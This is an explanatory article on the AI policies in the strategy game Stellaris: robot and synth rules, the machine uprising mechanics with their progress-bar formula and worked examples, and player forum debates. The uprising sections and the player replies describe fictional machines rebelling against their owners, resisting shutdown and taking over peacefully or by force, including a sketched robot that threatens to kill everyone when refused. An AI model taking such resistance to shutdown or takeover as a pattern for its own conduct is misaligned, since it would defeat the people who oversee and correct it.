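# AI Servitude, Outlawing and Synthetic Rights in the Strategy Game Stellaris

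## What is Stellaris, and what do its three AI policies do?

Stellaris is a space strategy game that the Swedish company Paradox Interactive released in 2016 and still updates. Each player governs an interstellar empire and competes with empires run by other people or the computer. The player chooses one of three policies on artificial intelligence, which outlaw sapient machines, keep them as property or make them citizens. The choice affects what the machines produce, how much upkeep they need, which jobs they may hold and whether they take part in politics. Machines kept as property may also rebel.

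### Empires, pops and laws

The game runs in real time, and the player pauses it to choose research, settle planets and decide which neighbours to befriend or fight (Ledger, *Stellaris*, 2026). A calendar counts months and years, so most costs and yields are given per month.

An empire's population is divided into units called pops. Each pop belongs to a species, lives on a planet and works a job there, and its output goes toward fleets, research and new colonies. Jobs fall into three strata: workers farm and mine, specialists do research or run factories, and rulers administer. The player sets pops' rights by species, and most pops have a happiness level.

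Every empire has ethics, the values its people hold, such as materialism, spiritualism or militarism. Each ethic can be ordinary or fanatic in strength. Ethics and technology determine which policies the player may choose. In its twelfth developer diary, a post about its plans for the game, Paradox described policies as essentially laws. They apply throughout the empire and stay in force until the player changes them or a faction, a political group within the population, forces a change. Pops like or dislike a policy according to their own ethics. The player has to wait between changes to a policy, for ten years of game time according to Gamepressure's *Stellaris*, a guide to an early version.

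An empire with more jobs than people can build robots to fill them. According to an undated player guide from TheGamer, which covers a version later than 2017, a technology called Robotic Workers unlocks an assembly plant. One roboticist in the plant produces two points a month, and a robot pop takes 100 points, so each one takes 50 months to build. A second plant on the same planet adds nothing, so players who want robots faster build one on every colony.

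Further research improves the machines in three steps. Robots can hold only worker jobs and cannot settle new planets or serve in the army. Droids can do both and can also take most specialist jobs. Neither robots nor droids feel happiness or are sapient, which in the game means having a mind and a will of one's own. The third level, synthetics or synths, comes late in the game, and the AI policy determines whether they are sapient.

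### From a law on robots to a law on sapience

The AI policy of 2016 was in practice a law about robots. An empire that outlawed AI purged its robotic workers and could not build new ones, even the simplest, which had no mind. But it could still research sapient AI and install it on a warship. In developer diary 78, from 2017, Paradox admitted that the policy had "always seemed inconsistent" and announced plans to rebuild it.

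The new policy arrived with version 1.8, which Paradox named "Čapek" after the Czech writer whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot". The policy covers synths and sapient combat computers, the ship components that put a thinking machine in charge of a vessel in battle. None of its three settings affects robots or droids.

Paradox also changed when players have to choose an AI policy. It turned Sentient AI, a technology the game had classed as dangerous, into Positronic AI, which is harmless in itself and raises research speed by 5 per cent instead of 10. The AI policy appears in the list of laws only after an empire has researched Positronic AI, because Paradox considered the policy irrelevant before then. A player can therefore run an economy full of robots and droids for a long time before having to decide anything about machine minds.

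The redesign also seems to have reduced the conflict between machines and religious empires. In the replies to Paradox's *Stellaris Dev Diary #84*, published a few weeks after diary 78, one player remarked that spiritualists no longer minded robots, droids or "shackled AI" and objected only to sentient machines. Another expected that spiritualist empires would still have to ban AI sapience because they do not believe that machines have souls. These comments show only how players reading the announcements understood the change.

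### Outlawed

In version 1.8, the Outlawed policy, despite its name, lets an empire research synths and build as many as it likes. Existing synths keep their jobs but lose their sapience, and with it the ability to feel happiness. Paradox called the result "slightly upgraded droids".

TheGamer's account of the later rules matches this description. An outlawed synth can take most specialist jobs, with exceptions like those for droids, and can never be a ruler. Paradox did not say whether such a synth can join a faction, but a pop treated like a droid presumably takes no part in politics.

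This arrangement suits the owners economically, because the machines need little housing and no consumer goods, and Paradox listed no penalty to their output. The drawback is military. Outlawed blocks both research into sapient combat computers and their use, which closes the 2016 loophole.

In this model, a government can switch off sapience in every synth in the empire by changing a law. The player can change the law again after the waiting period, so the government can presumably switch sapience back on.

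### Servitude

The servitude policy permits sapient AI but makes it property. Synths keep their minds, but the law restricts their free will. In version 1.8, this restriction makes them produce slightly less energy and research, though Paradox gave no percentage. Synths in servitude also cannot join factions.

According to TheGamer's table of machine types, synths in servitude can hold specialist jobs, including those closed to droids, but not ruler jobs. They are also sapient and subject to happiness, so they can be miserable with no lawful outlet, a combination that neither of the other settings produces. With the expansion Synthetic Dawn (2017) installed, Servitude is also the setting that can lead to a machine uprising.

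In return, an empire that keeps synths in servitude gets sapient workers who need no more housing or consumer goods than mindless machines, and its fleet can use sapient combat computers.

Ownership brings a smaller benefit through a trait called Domestic Protocols, which raises the happiness of the pops who own the machines. Version 1.8 let players design their own machine models. Research into Machine Templates gives one point to spend on machine-only traits, and later engineering research gives more. A finished design is available at once for new machines, and an engineering project converts old ones to it. Once synths become citizens, Domestic Protocols loses its effect and players can no longer add it to new designs. The trait presumably represents household service, which free synths do not owe to anyone.

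### Citizen Rights

Under Citizen Rights, sapient AIs have full individual rights. Synths work without the production penalty, feel happiness, and can hold ruler jobs and join factions. Faction membership could matter a good deal because, in the design Paradox described before release, a faction could force a policy change that then stayed in place for quite a while. Citizen synths could therefore, at least in principle, help change the policies they live under, unlike synths in servitude.

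Synths that gain citizenship no longer have owners, and they need more upkeep, according to figures from TheGamer. Every machine pop uses one energy credit a month and no food, whatever the law. A pop without citizenship takes up half a unit of housing and half a unit of amenities, the services that keep a planet content, and needs no consumer goods. A citizen synth takes up a full unit of housing and a full unit of amenities. It also uses consumer goods, in amounts that depend on its job and the living standard the player has chosen for its species. A worker uses 0.05 to 1 a month, a specialist 0.25 to 1, and a ruler 0.4 to 1.

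Twenty synths in worker jobs need 10 units of housing, 10 of amenities and no consumer goods if they are property. If they are citizens, they need 20 units of housing, 20 of amenities and between 1 and 20 units of consumer goods every month. Because the minimum is so low, a player can grant them citizenship and still keep them poor.

| | Outlawed | Servitude | Citizen Rights | Rule from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
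| Sapience | Removed | Kept, with free will restricted | Kept | Paradox, version 1.8 |
| Happiness | None | Yes | Yes | TheGamer, undated |
| Highest job | Most specialist jobs | Specialist | Ruler | TheGamer, undated |
| Output | No stated penalty | Slightly less energy and research | No stated penalty | Paradox, version 1.8 |
| Housing and amenities per pop | 0.5 of each | 0.5 of each | 1 of each | TheGamer, undated |
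| Consumer goods per month | None | None | 0.05 to 1 | TheGamer, undated |
| Factions | Presumably closed | Closed | Open | Paradox, version 1.8 |
| Sapient combat computers | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Paradox, version 1.8 |
| Domestic Protocols | Works | Works | No effect | Paradox, version 1.8 |
| Owner may disassemble | Yes | Yes | No | Paradox, version 1.8 |

### How an empire gets rid of its machines

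Version 1.8 has a Robotic Workers policy, which Paradox announced in diary 84. It determines whether an empire may build and keep robotic workers. If the player bans them, the game automatically disassembles every robot pop in the empire. The AI policy is separate, and none of its settings destroys a machine.

Players can combine the two laws in ways that the single law of 2016 did not allow. An empire can permit Robotic Workers but outlaw AI, which keeps its synths working without sapience. It can also ban Robotic Workers to avoid machines altogether, which leaves no synths for the AI policy to govern.

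A player can also disassemble machines manually, a few at a time. Paradox brought this option back in version 1.8 because outlawing AI no longer purged robots, which would have left players no way to remove particular ones. It applies to robots, droids and any synths without citizen rights. Disassembly works exactly like the game's "extermination" purge, in which a government kills off part of its own population, and the pops die fairly quickly.

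Diary 84 made this power part of a wider legal system. After players responded to diary 78, Paradox restored manual purging for biological pops too, but only for slaves and for pre-sapients (species that have not reached full sapience) where no law protects them. The only other pops that players can purge manually are machines without citizen rights. One player asked to be able to purge anyone, including ordinary citizens. The designer refused, but added that players could easily change the rule with a mod, a player-made modification of the game.

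In version 1.8, the policy on pre-sapients runs from Extermination through Livestock and Tolerated to Protected. Under Protected, nobody may purge them, even though they are not citizens. The AI policy has no such middle status for synths, so a synth's owner can dismantle it at any time unless it has full citizenship.

### Which of these rules still hold in version 4.6

The diaries describe the game as it was in 2017, and Paradox has since rebuilt much of what surrounds the AI policy. In version 1.8, pops still occupied tiles on a planet's surface, while TheGamer's guide describes a later economy of jobs, housing and amenities. That later version keeps the framework of the redesign, with a separate Robotic Workers policy, three settings for AI, and synths whose sapience and happiness depend on the setting. The 2017 diary is the only source here for the production penalty under Servitude and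 the rule about Domestic Protocols.

The current version, 4.6 "Corona Borealis", came out on 23 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 2game.info's *Stellarisの拡張Willpowerが配信 銀河の半分を思想で染めれば勝利* (2026), lists its main changes. A Philosopher King can now govern the capital, a technology opens a fifth seat on the ruling council, and starbases repair themselves five times faster outside combat. Suppressing or promoting a faction now takes 1,000 units of Unity, a resource that represents social cohesion, and a faction that the player crushes stays away for 15 to 25 years. None of these changes affects the AI policy. If citizen synths still join factions, though, the faction changes affect how much citizenship benefits them, because a government can now spend Unity to silence a faction for years.

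A news summary is weak evidence that nothing else changed, since the official patch notes are much longer. The basic choice between the three settings has probably survived, but the old numbers, such as half a unit of housing per pop or 50 months per robot, are less certain. Two months earlier, version 4.5 "Cygnus" had reworked how the game groups its pops, and these figures come from the older system. According to GamerHeadlines' *Stellaris 4.5 Cygnus Update Live With 350+ Fixes* (2026), the rework broke saved games from earlier versions.

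### Machines that govern themselves

The AI policy covers machines that live under somebody else's government, but Synthetic Dawn also let players run a Machine Intelligence, a state whose members form a single networked mind. Robots that it captures from other empires become drones that can work any job and are unaffected by happiness, so a law on machine rights would have little to regulate. Under the older rules that TheGamer describes, pops with the trait "Machine" could not exist outside a Machine Intelligence, while robots and synths that other species built had the trait "Mechanical" and could live inside or outside one.

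The expansion Utopia (2017) also lets a biological people become synthetic through Synthetic Evolution, a perk that converts every pop, leader and army in the empire.

The Machine Age, an expansion released in May 2024, made it possible to found an empire of individual machines. Its members are separate persons under an ordinary form of government, and no biological owner has to free them. The expansion also made mach
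species' needs more like those of other species. TheGamer describes older rules under which a built machine has a habitability bonus of 200 per cent and can live anywhere. A developer diary from the time of the expansion, reproduced in *News Liste Stellaris*, gives machines a habitability of at least 50 per cent on any world, which technology and traits can raise. Some machines begin with a home climate, such as ocean worlds for Subaquatic Machines.

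Willpower, an expansion that Paradox and the studio Abrakam released alongside version 4.6, is mainly about ethics. An ethic that an empire holds fanatically can become an Ideology and spread to other empires, where pops who adopt it form factions against their rulers. Paradox's press release, reprinted in full in Saving Content's *Willpower expansion for Stellaris, focused on ideologies set to launch* (2026), also announces Galactic Halls, movable structures that extend an Ideology's reach, and a justification for war that lets an empire impose its beliefs on others. An empire that strays from its doctrine risks revolt at home. The game tracks this through Momentum, which compares the Ideology's current strength with its strength ten years earlier.

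A new victory condition, Force of Will, requires half of the galaxy's population to follow the player's Ideology. According to 2game.info, every empire that shares the Ideology shares the victory, but militarist, authoritarian and xenophobic Ideologies cannot attempt it. In practice it is less peaceful than it sounds. In Output Lag's *Stellaris* (2026), the reviewer earned 2 points for converting pops and 100 for winning an ideological war, and one war against a hive mind raised his share of the galaxy from 13 to 23 per cent. He played for 12 hours without reaching the end, and found that the Ideology mostly ran in the background after an initial burst of decisions.

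For machines, Willpower adds an origin (an empire's starting backstory) called Lost Makers. According to Saving Content, a Machine Intelligence with this origin searches the stars for its creators, whose story is connected with one of the Precursors, the vanished civilisations whose traces explorers find around the galaxy.

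## What makes machines rebel in the game?

Paradox has designed the machine revolt three times. The 2016 version was a war against the whole galaxy. In 2017 Paradox replaced it with a rebellion inside a single empire, and in 2022 it turned that rebellion into a crisis with a progress bar. In all three versions, the main risk of revolt comes from keeping many machines without rights. The versions differ in how well granting rights prevents a revolt and in what happens when an owner tries to switch the machines off.

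### The galactic revolt of 2016

Late in a game of Stellaris, a disaster called a crisis can threaten every empire at once. In developer diary 30, from April 2016, Paradox Interactive named robot workers as one of the technologies that could cause one. Researching them was safe, and the danger came from using them. The more sentient robots there were in the galaxy, the more likely they were to decide that organic life was unfit to exist.

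The rules in the finished game were more complicated. According to a Fandom fan wiki's description of version 1.3, each month of research into Synthetic Workers could start a countdown of 70 to 100 years. When it ended, the empire might get a chance to avoid a revolt by signing an accord that restored its robots' rights or by perfecting a "servant AI". If it did neither, the revolt broke out within one to three years.

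The risk of an unavoidable revolt rose with the number of synths in the empire, and it was roughly half as high under Citizen Rights as under Servitude. With five synths or fewer, the risk was 10 per cent under Servitude and 5 per cent under Citizen Rights. With 16 or more, it was 75.8 per cent under Servitude and 36.1 per cent under Citizen Rights.

An empire could also suffer for what its neighbours did. The rebel state, the Machine Consciousness, refused all diplomacy and attacked even empires that had signed the accord. Across the galaxy, each synth turned into two hostile armies and each droid into one, unless their empire had signed the accord. The rebels enslaved the organic pops on planets they took. Their secret agents could smuggle in a hydrogen bomb, destroy a spaceport or try to kill a leader, each about once every 35 years on average. Computer players without an accord or a servant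 AI had a 90 per cent chance each month of having to outlaw AI, while human players could carry on as before.

### A rebellion inside one empire

Version 1.8 split the old crisis in two. The free update added the Contingency, an ancient machine power that attacks the whole galaxy late in the game. The paid expansion Synthetic Dawn added the machine uprising, which involves one empire and its own robots. In developer diary 81, Paradox Interactive stressed that the uprising was new and that anything reused from the old crisis had gone into the Contingency.

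According to TheGamer, the Contingency badly weakens fleets that use sentient combat AI, which tempts players to outlaw AI and scrap their synths. Doing so may set off an uprising, leaving the empire to fight both the rebels and the Contingency.

The idea for the uprising came from the backstories of the machine empires in Synthetic Dawn, most of which had overthrown their creators. The designers wondered whether a machine empire could also form during play, within an empire that had come to rely on robots. Under the 2017 rules, an uprising became possible once an empire that used many robots had researched Positronic AI. Further research, such as Synthetic Workers or Sapient Combat Computers, made it more likely.

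Outlawing AI made an uprising much less likely but did not rule it out. Diary 81 added a penalty that diary 78 had not listed, which was that synths under the ban would produce significantly less energy and research. Citizen Rights prevented the uprising altogether, but citizens had higher upkeep, and the change angered the pops who had owned the synths.

Before an uprising, robots always gave warning by behaving erratically, ignoring their programming or defying their owners. The player decided how to respond to each incident, and the responses changed both the chance of a revolt and the likely character of the rebels. After the first warning, removing the machines' sapience or ordering a general disassembly could trigger the revolt immediately, so the safe time to do either was before any sign of trouble, when the player had the least reason to.

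Paradox wrote that an uprising was never inevitable, even in an empire that cruelly oppressed its synths. Most empires with synths would go through a whole game without one. According to a post on Paradox Interactive's forum, an empire can have only one uprising.

When the robots revolted, they founded an independent state, seized several worlds, received a fleet and went to war with their former owners. A human player could fight the machines or switch sides and lead them. The war ended only when one side totally defeated and annexed the other.

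### What the rebels become

In the 2017 design, the rebels always formed a single networked mind. A post on Paradox Interactive's forum uses this to explain the exemption for citizens. According to the post, synths and droids network with one another to get around the limits in their programming, and the machine empire grows out of that network. Citizen synths already have free will, so they have little reason to give it up by joining a hive mind.

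Most uprisings produced an ordinary machine empire. More rarely, the rebels became Driven Assimilators, who turn organic pops into cyborgs and absorb them into the network. Machines that had suffered particular cruelty could become Determined Exterminators, who try to kill all organic life. This was most likely if they had rebelled because someone tried to shut them down.

Rogue Servitors never emerge from an uprising. These machines keep organic pops in comfort as "bio-trophies", and Paradox thought their backstory did not fit a slave revolt. Players can still choose them at the start of a game. In *Stellaris Dev Diary #424*, Eladrin (2026) introduced a variant, Hospitality Servitors, who run a cruise ship for demanding organic passengers.

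### The progress bar of 2022

Version 3.4 introduced situations, crises that players can follow on a progress bar. Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #253* lists a machine uprising situation that replaced the 2017 event and still required Synthetic Dawn. The same update fixed the rebel states, which had started with unreasonably large fleets and could go bankrupt immediately.

The game calls the new situation AI-Related Incidents. FandomSpot's *How To Prevent AI Rebellions in Stellaris*, an undated guide to these rules, gives four conditions for it:

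- The empire has researched Synthetics or Sapient Combat Simulations.
- At least 25 per cent of its pops are mechanical.
- Its AI policy is not Citizen Rights.
- It has not taken The Flesh is Weak, a perk that turns its people into cyborgs.

From the mid-game year, 2300 by default, the game checks every ten years whether an empire meets all four conditions. If it does, the check has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. Over five such checks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

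The first successful check does not always start the situation. A blog's copy of the community wiki's page on situations, published under the unrelated title *Ai Wont Continue Enigmatic Fortress Event*, gives the fullest account of what happens next and of the monthly numbers, as of version 3.5. In a third of cases, the situation begins immediately. In the rest, the player gets a chain of events called Computational Overclocking, which offers 5 per cent faster research for 500 energy. Whatever the player answers, the chain ends with a 67 per cent chance that the situation starts, between 6 and 12 months after the first event. If it does not, the next successful check always starts it. Overall, five checks have about a 75 per cent chance of leading to the situation.

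The 75 per cent figure is compatible with Paradox's 2017 statement that most empires with synths never see an uprising. That statement covered all empires with synths, including those that free them. The 75 per cent applies only to an empire that keeps at least a quarter of its population as machines without citizenship for fifty years. It is also the chance that the situation starts, and many situations never reach a revolt.

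### How the bar moves

The bar runs from 0 to 100. At 100 the machines revolt, and below 0 the situation ends. In version 3.5, monthly progress depends mainly on how many robots the empire has and what jobs they do:

monthly progress = −2 + min(5, W/200 + S/50) + min(5, 5w + 20s)

W and S are the numbers of robots in worker and specialist jobs, and w and s are their shares of all pops, written as decimals (10 per cent is 0.1). The second term depends on the number of robots and the third on their share of the population. Neither term can exceed 5. A robot in a specialist job counts four times as much as one in a worker job.

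The formula makes some situations harmless. In an empire of 200 pops with 50 worker robots and no specialist ones, the situation can start because a quarter of the pops are mechanical. But the bar falls by 0.5 a month, so a situation that starts at 0 ends almost immediately. In an empire of that size, the bar rises only if there are at least 67 worker robots.

The bar rises by 2 points for each robot the owner disassembles, by 1 for each robot the owner displaces, and by 25 if the owner outlaws AI or robotic workers while the situation is running. From 33 points, robots produce 20 per cent less than usual, and from 67 points they produce 50 per cent less than usual.

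The owner has two other ways to respond. The first is to choose one of three approaches, which FandomSpot lists as maintaining current measures, outlawing robots and granting them citizenship. Choosing to outlaw robots or grant them citizenship is final. The second is to complete one of two special projects, Neutralize Rampant AI or the quicker Panicked Measures. Either project costs 500 energy and 1,000 Unity and ends the situation, but has harmful side effects, which are worse with Panicked Measures.

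### Cruelty points

The game also keeps a score of how harshly the owner treats the machines. When the situation begins, the robots ask whether they have souls. Answering "no" adds one cruelty point and "yes" removes two. Fanatic materialists have a third answer, which leaves the score unchanged.

Each month there is then a 45 per cent chance of a further event, and each event can happen only once. Three of the events in the wiki copy affect the score:

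| Event | Harsh choice: +1 point and +5 progress | Lenient choice: −1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Work Process | Scrap the robots for 1,000 alloys | Gain two robot pops, but lose 5% happiness on the planet for ten years |
| A Home of Their Own | Send in the labourers anyway and lose one robot pop | Believe the robots and lose 10% of monthly Unity for ten years |
| A Silent Congregation | Scrap the robots, usually for 500 alloys | Tolerate the gathering and lose 10% of the planet's Unity from jobs for ten years |

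Two of the harsh choices bring in alloys immediately, while every lenient one penalizes the owner for ten years. A player who thinks only about the next few months therefore has good reason to choose a harsh option.

When an owner has more than 20 cruelty points, the bar rises by an extra 5 a month. The harshest answers to the soul question and all three events add only four points in total, so the owner can pass 20 only by purging robots.

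The score also influences what kind of state the rebels form. With no cruelty points, they have a 23 per cent chance of becoming Driven Assimilators and about a 1 per cent chance of becoming Determined Exterminators. Cruelty points raise both chances. Purging or outlawing robots during the situation, or owning robots with the Domestic Protocols trait, makes Determined Exterminators much more likely.

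The new state takes between 25 and 75 per cent of the old empire's systems, depending on the share of pops that are mechanical. As in 2017, a human player may switch sides.

### Two empires under the version 3.5 rules

The first example is an empire of 200 pops, with 40 robots in worker jobs and 20 in specialist jobs. The count term is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and the share term is 1 + 2 = 3. Under Servitude, the bar therefore rises by 1.6 points a month and reaches 100 after 63 months.

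If the government outlaws AI, specialist robots count only as much as workers. The two terms then total 1.8, and the bar falls by 0.2 a month. But the change of law first adds 25 points, which take 125 months to wear off, and a single harsh choice in an event undoes 25 months of that decline. Timing matters even more, because the bar has passed 75 after 47 months under Servitude, and outlawing AI then starts the revolt immediately.

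Banning robotic workers is worse. If the ban still disassembled every robot in version 3.5, as it did in version 1.8, it would add 25 points itself and up to 120 more for the 60 robots, which is more than enough to fill the bar. So the 2017 warning about shutdowns still applies, although the player can now calculate much of the danger in advance.

Citizen Rights works far better in this empire. It subtracts 5 points a month, and another 20 if the two robot terms total less than 7.2. Here they total 3.6, so the bar falls by 23.4 a month and the situation ends within five months.

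The second empire has 400 pops, including 200 robots in specialist jobs. The count term is 4 and the share term reaches its maximum of 5. Under Servitude, the bar rises by 7 a month, which leaves 15 months until the revolt. Citizen Rights subtracts 5 from the monthly rise, but the further reduction of 20 does not apply because the robot terms add up to 9. The bar therefore still rises by 2 a month.

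| Starting from 0 points | Servitude | Outlawed during the situation | Citizen Rights during the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 pops, 40 worker and 20 specialist robots | +1.6 a month, revolt after 63 months | +25 at once, then −0.2 a month | −23.4 a month, situation ends |
| 400 pops, 200 specialist robots | +7 a month, revolt after 15 months | +25 at once, then +1.5 a month, revolt after 50 months | +2 a month, revolt after 50 months |

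The second empire can still delay the rebellion by moving its robots into worker jobs. If all 200 moved, the bar would rise by 1.5 a month under Servitude, and Citizen Rights would end the situation as quickly as in the first empire.

Just below the limit of 7.2, granting the machines citizenship ends the situation within months, but at 7.2 the bar still rises by 0.2 a month after they become citizens. In an empire of 400 pops, 110 specialist robots are enough to reach the limit. Citizenship prevents the situation if granted before it starts, but granting it afterwards may be too late for an empire that depends heavily on skilled machines.

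These results cover only the AI policy. The wiki copy lists no monthly effect for outlawing robots or granting them citizenship, and either could change the outcome.

### Changes since 2024

Until version 3.12, released in 2024, rebels always formed a single mind. According to Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #343*, uprisings can now also found a state of individual machines if the player owns The Machine Age. Cyborg empires seem to have lost their protection from uprisings at about the same time. In the replies to Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #345*, one player complained that The Flesh is Weak no longer prevented an uprising. Another said the danger begins at 75 robot pops or 25 per cent of the population.

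Until May 2026, only owners of the Synthetic Dawn expansion could have a machine uprising. Paradox made the expansion part of the base game that month, as PDX-Loke (2026) announced in *Stellaris 4.3.6 patch released (checksum 6ccb)*, so every copy now includes the uprising.

For some time before version 4.4, the uprising barely worked. Eladrin's June 2026 notes list a fix for a fault that required robots to outnumber organic pops by 100 to 1 before an uprising had even a slight chance of success. The likely cause is a change in population scale, since a colony with more than 60 pops counted as large in version 3.5, while the 4.4 notes describe a well-developed planet as one with 2,500 or more. The same fix made the bar respond in finer steps when an owner disassembles or displaces robots.

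The notes include no new monthly values. The count term from version 3.5 cannot apply unchanged to populations of this size, because a few thousand robots would always push it to its maximum. The share term does not depend on population size and may still apply, but the months in the two examples are reliable only for version 3.5.

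## What do players and commentators say about the policies and the uprising?

Players argued about the machine revolt in replies to Paradox's developer diaries before Stellaris went on sale. The argument later spread to the forums of the online game store Steam. Some players discuss how a society should treat thinking machines or what such machines would do with their freedom, while others discuss only which policy best helps them win. These threads are too few to show what players in general think. The press has mostly written about Paradox's own use of generative AI instead.

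### Would free machines spare their makers?

Several people who replied to Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #30* in April 2016 wanted to know whether treating robots well would make a difference in a revolt. One asked whether the rebels would spare an empire that had given its machines equal rights, or even ally with it. Another hoped for a peace like the one in Mass Effect 3, a science-fiction game in which the player can reconcile the geth, a race of machines, with the quarians who built them.

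One player reasoned that coexistence had to be possible, because nobody would research a technology that always ended in revolt. The player expected the risk to grow with each dangerous technology, especially if the owner enslaved the robots or restricted their rights. The player called it a "much tougher question" whether anyone could make peace after a revolt had begun.

The guess about rights proved correct in the finished game. But the rebels refused all diplomacy, so an empire that had treated its own machines well could still end up at war with machines that had rebelled against another empire.

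Players also disagreed about whether empires already ruled by machines should face the uprising. In the replies to Paradox Interactive's diary, one player argued that a people who had replaced themselves with synthetics should be safe, since a revolt against them would be like Catholic zealots rising against the Pope. Another compared it instead to the Reformation, in which Luther did not care who headed the Catholic world. Machine rule would remove the rebels' reason to revolt if they hate organic life, but it would make little difference if they object to their rulers.

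In one reply, a player questioned whether defeat by machines had to count as a loss, since a civilisation overrun by sentient AI might see itself as having given birth to the next stage of sentience. The player liked that Paradox games let people choose their own goals.

### Is "AI" one thing?

The angriest post in the 2016 thread called the crisis "lazy and shallow" because it treated all AI as one group. The poster made the technical objection that one species' "Apple" robots could not simply join up with another species' "Microsoft" robots. The poster also argued that mach
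cultures would differ. Some machines might like organics and resent the idea of killing them, and they would hardly change their minds because somebody across the galaxy had mistreated a different population of AI.

Another player joked that the Apple and Microsoft machines might unite because they disliked being called by brand names. The joke is a fair answer to the technical complaint, since machines with different designs could still learn to communicate. The same player accepted the other complaint and hoped that some robots would look at the evidence and decide, of their own free will, that killing organics was wrong. Someone else imagined peaceful machines splitting off to fight alongside organics. A third player looked forward to two rebellions with opposite values fighting an eternal war while their former owners watched.

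The complaint about culture is hard to answer on the game's own terms, because a sapient machine is supposed to have a will of its own, yet under the 2016 rules a synth's will made no difference once the revolt began. The 2017 redesign partly addressed the complaint by limiting each uprising to one empire.

### Should citizenship guarantee loyalty?

When Paradox announced in August 2017 that Citizen Rights would prevent any uprising, some players thought the rule made things too easy. In one of the first replies to Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #81*, a player objected that citizenship should not guarantee "eternal loyalty" and asked for robotic extremists or isolationists. Another player wanted a "Machine Supremacist" faction, with an automatic revolt if a synth from an anti-organic faction won an election.

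In a longer reply, one commenter agreed that freeing synths should have consequences, but expected the trouble to come from the organic population. The commenter argued that synths are far more capable than unaltered organics, so once free to compete, they would take the best jobs and the leadership positions. Organics would then become second-class citizens in practice, whatever the law said, which would cause major social upheaval.

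The player allowed an exception if the organic population had also changed through one of the game's three "ascension" paths. Genetic engineering would let organics match the synths. Psionic powers, which robots presumably could not have, would make the two groups "different but equal". Synthetic evolution would turn the organics into machines.

An empire would then have to time citizenship carefully, because granting it too early would risk mass unemployment, a de facto machine takeover and an organic uprising, while waiting too long would risk a machine uprising.

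Other players discussed how to turn this into rules. One suggested that Citizen Rights should create an "Inferiority Complex" that would lower every biological pop's happiness by 20 points and add 40 points of unrest. Each of two ascension perks would remove half of both penalties, so an empire with both perks would have no penalty. Another player wanted the penalty to fade as society got used to its new citizens, and an earlier suggestion had the initial unhappiness last 20 years.

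The premise that synths are more able than organic workers had some basis in the 2017 game. In the replies to Paradox Interactive's *Stellaris Dev Diary #78*, one player said a synthetic population had a 20 per cent advantage in everything except food and unity. The claim that citizenship leads to unemployment is weaker. Synths in servitude can also do specialist work, so they could displace organic workers well before anyone frees them, whereas competition for power begins with citizenship.

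Paradox did include a narrower grievance. According to a reply in Paradox Interactive's thread on diary 81, pops resented losing their property but had no particular objection to free synths. Even someone who supported freedom for synths in principle would be "miffed" at having one taken away, and the same applied to the owners of emancipated biological slaves. Egalitarians minded less about losing pops of any kind, and materialists minded less about losing robots.

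### Could machines take over peacefully?

Several players in the same discussion wanted a way for an organic empire to turn gradually into Rogue Servitors, the machines that keep organic people in comfort. One suggested a chain of decisions that begins when birth rates fall and the government can either encourage people to have children or build more robots to do the work. Later, it can hand its defence to military AI. Organic pops who dislike where their society is heading eventually riot, and the player has to decide whether to let the machines take charge.

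Another player wanted this to happen only under Citizen Rights, in an empire that could no longer function without its robots. This was partly for balance, since a slow loss of control would give players some reason to hesitate before always choosing citizenship.

A third suggestion was that once machines made up more than 60 per cent of the population, they should demand to become caretakers and revolt if the government refused. Someone replied with a sketch of a robot that offers to write its master's report so that the master can rest, then threatens to kill everyone when the master declines.

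One player proposed that rebels should become Servitors if their makers had built science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws into them. These laws require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. Another player replied that robots bound by the Three Laws could not rebel.

One player also objected to the rule that a war with the rebels ends only in total annexation. The player argued that partial annexation or a "white peace", in which neither side gains anything, would make the game more interesting, especially when a third empire joins in. Under the 2017 rules, an empire and its former robots could never coexist as neighbours, although another reply pointed out that an ordinary machine empire resembles the geth, who broke free of their creators and then kept to themselves.

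### Which policy wins?

Other players cared only about the in-game benefits. In July 2017, one asked in the thread on diary 78 what Servitude was good for, when outlawing AI gave an empire improved droids and Servitude gave it unhappy synths and instability. The player thought neither policy was useful for research.

Another player answered that synths in servitude would probably still do better research than synths without self-awareness. They could also keep the traits that only property can have, and the fleet could use sapient combat computers. The downside was a higher risk of rebellion. Diary 81 confirmed the guess about research three weeks later.

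The answer makes a reasonable case for choosing Servitude over Outlawed, but a less convincing one for choosing it over Citizen Rights. Servitude's only advantages over Citizen Rights are lower upkeep, the property-only traits and the goodwill of the owners.

In the same thread, a player running a slave empire asked for a way to kill one or two biological slaves at a time to make room for a preferred species. The player thought this should raise the risk of revolt "like hell", because the remaining slaves would see what awaited them.

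### A revolt that took half an empire

In *machine uprising question* on Steam, gegejake (2024) complained about losing half an empire's planets, including the capital and the most industrialised systems, to the later version of the uprising. The situation began after 120 years of play, and its progress bar kept rising even though the player tried to give the robots full rights. The rebels had the same technology and economy as the old empire and a much stronger navy. Gegejake said that there had been no warning and that the only way to prevent the uprising seemed to be to build fewer robots, which defeated the purpose of buying an expansion about them.

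The four players who answered disagreed about the remedy:

- Vovarush said an uprising could only be prevented beforehand, by not researching synths, by granting them full rights as soon as the research was done, or by turning the population into synths or cyborgs.
- Razorblade listed similar precautions but had always found the rebels "pathetically weak", and recommended a bigger fleet, more allies or switching to the machines' side.
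- Cinnamoon_dragon said it was already too late for rights. A spiritualist empire should do without robots or keep them dumb.
- Big mean bunny had always stopped the chain of events by researching synth leaders and allowing them to serve.

The next evening, gegejake added that the empire was xenophobic and its robots "could not get full rights". The case therefore does not show that late citizenship fails. Under the version 3.5 rules, late citizenship could still end the situation in many empires, so Cinnamoon_dragon's advice is too pessimistic as a general rule.

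Vovarush replied to the complaint about the lack of warning that the game marks dangerous technologies for a reason. Players had argued about those marks in 2016. One disliked them because real societies often can't tell that a decision is bad when they make it, and gave nuclear power as an example. Another hated games that expect people to read a whole wiki before playing, and a third said they would have doubted the competence of scientists who gave no warning about self-aware AI. Players can see from the mark that synths are risky, but those with a xenophobic empire also need to know that the usual remedy is unavailable.

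Players in the Steam thread discussed citizenship for the robots only as a way to avoid losing planets, and none recommended rights because they thought the robots deserved them.

### An expansion about AI, made with AI

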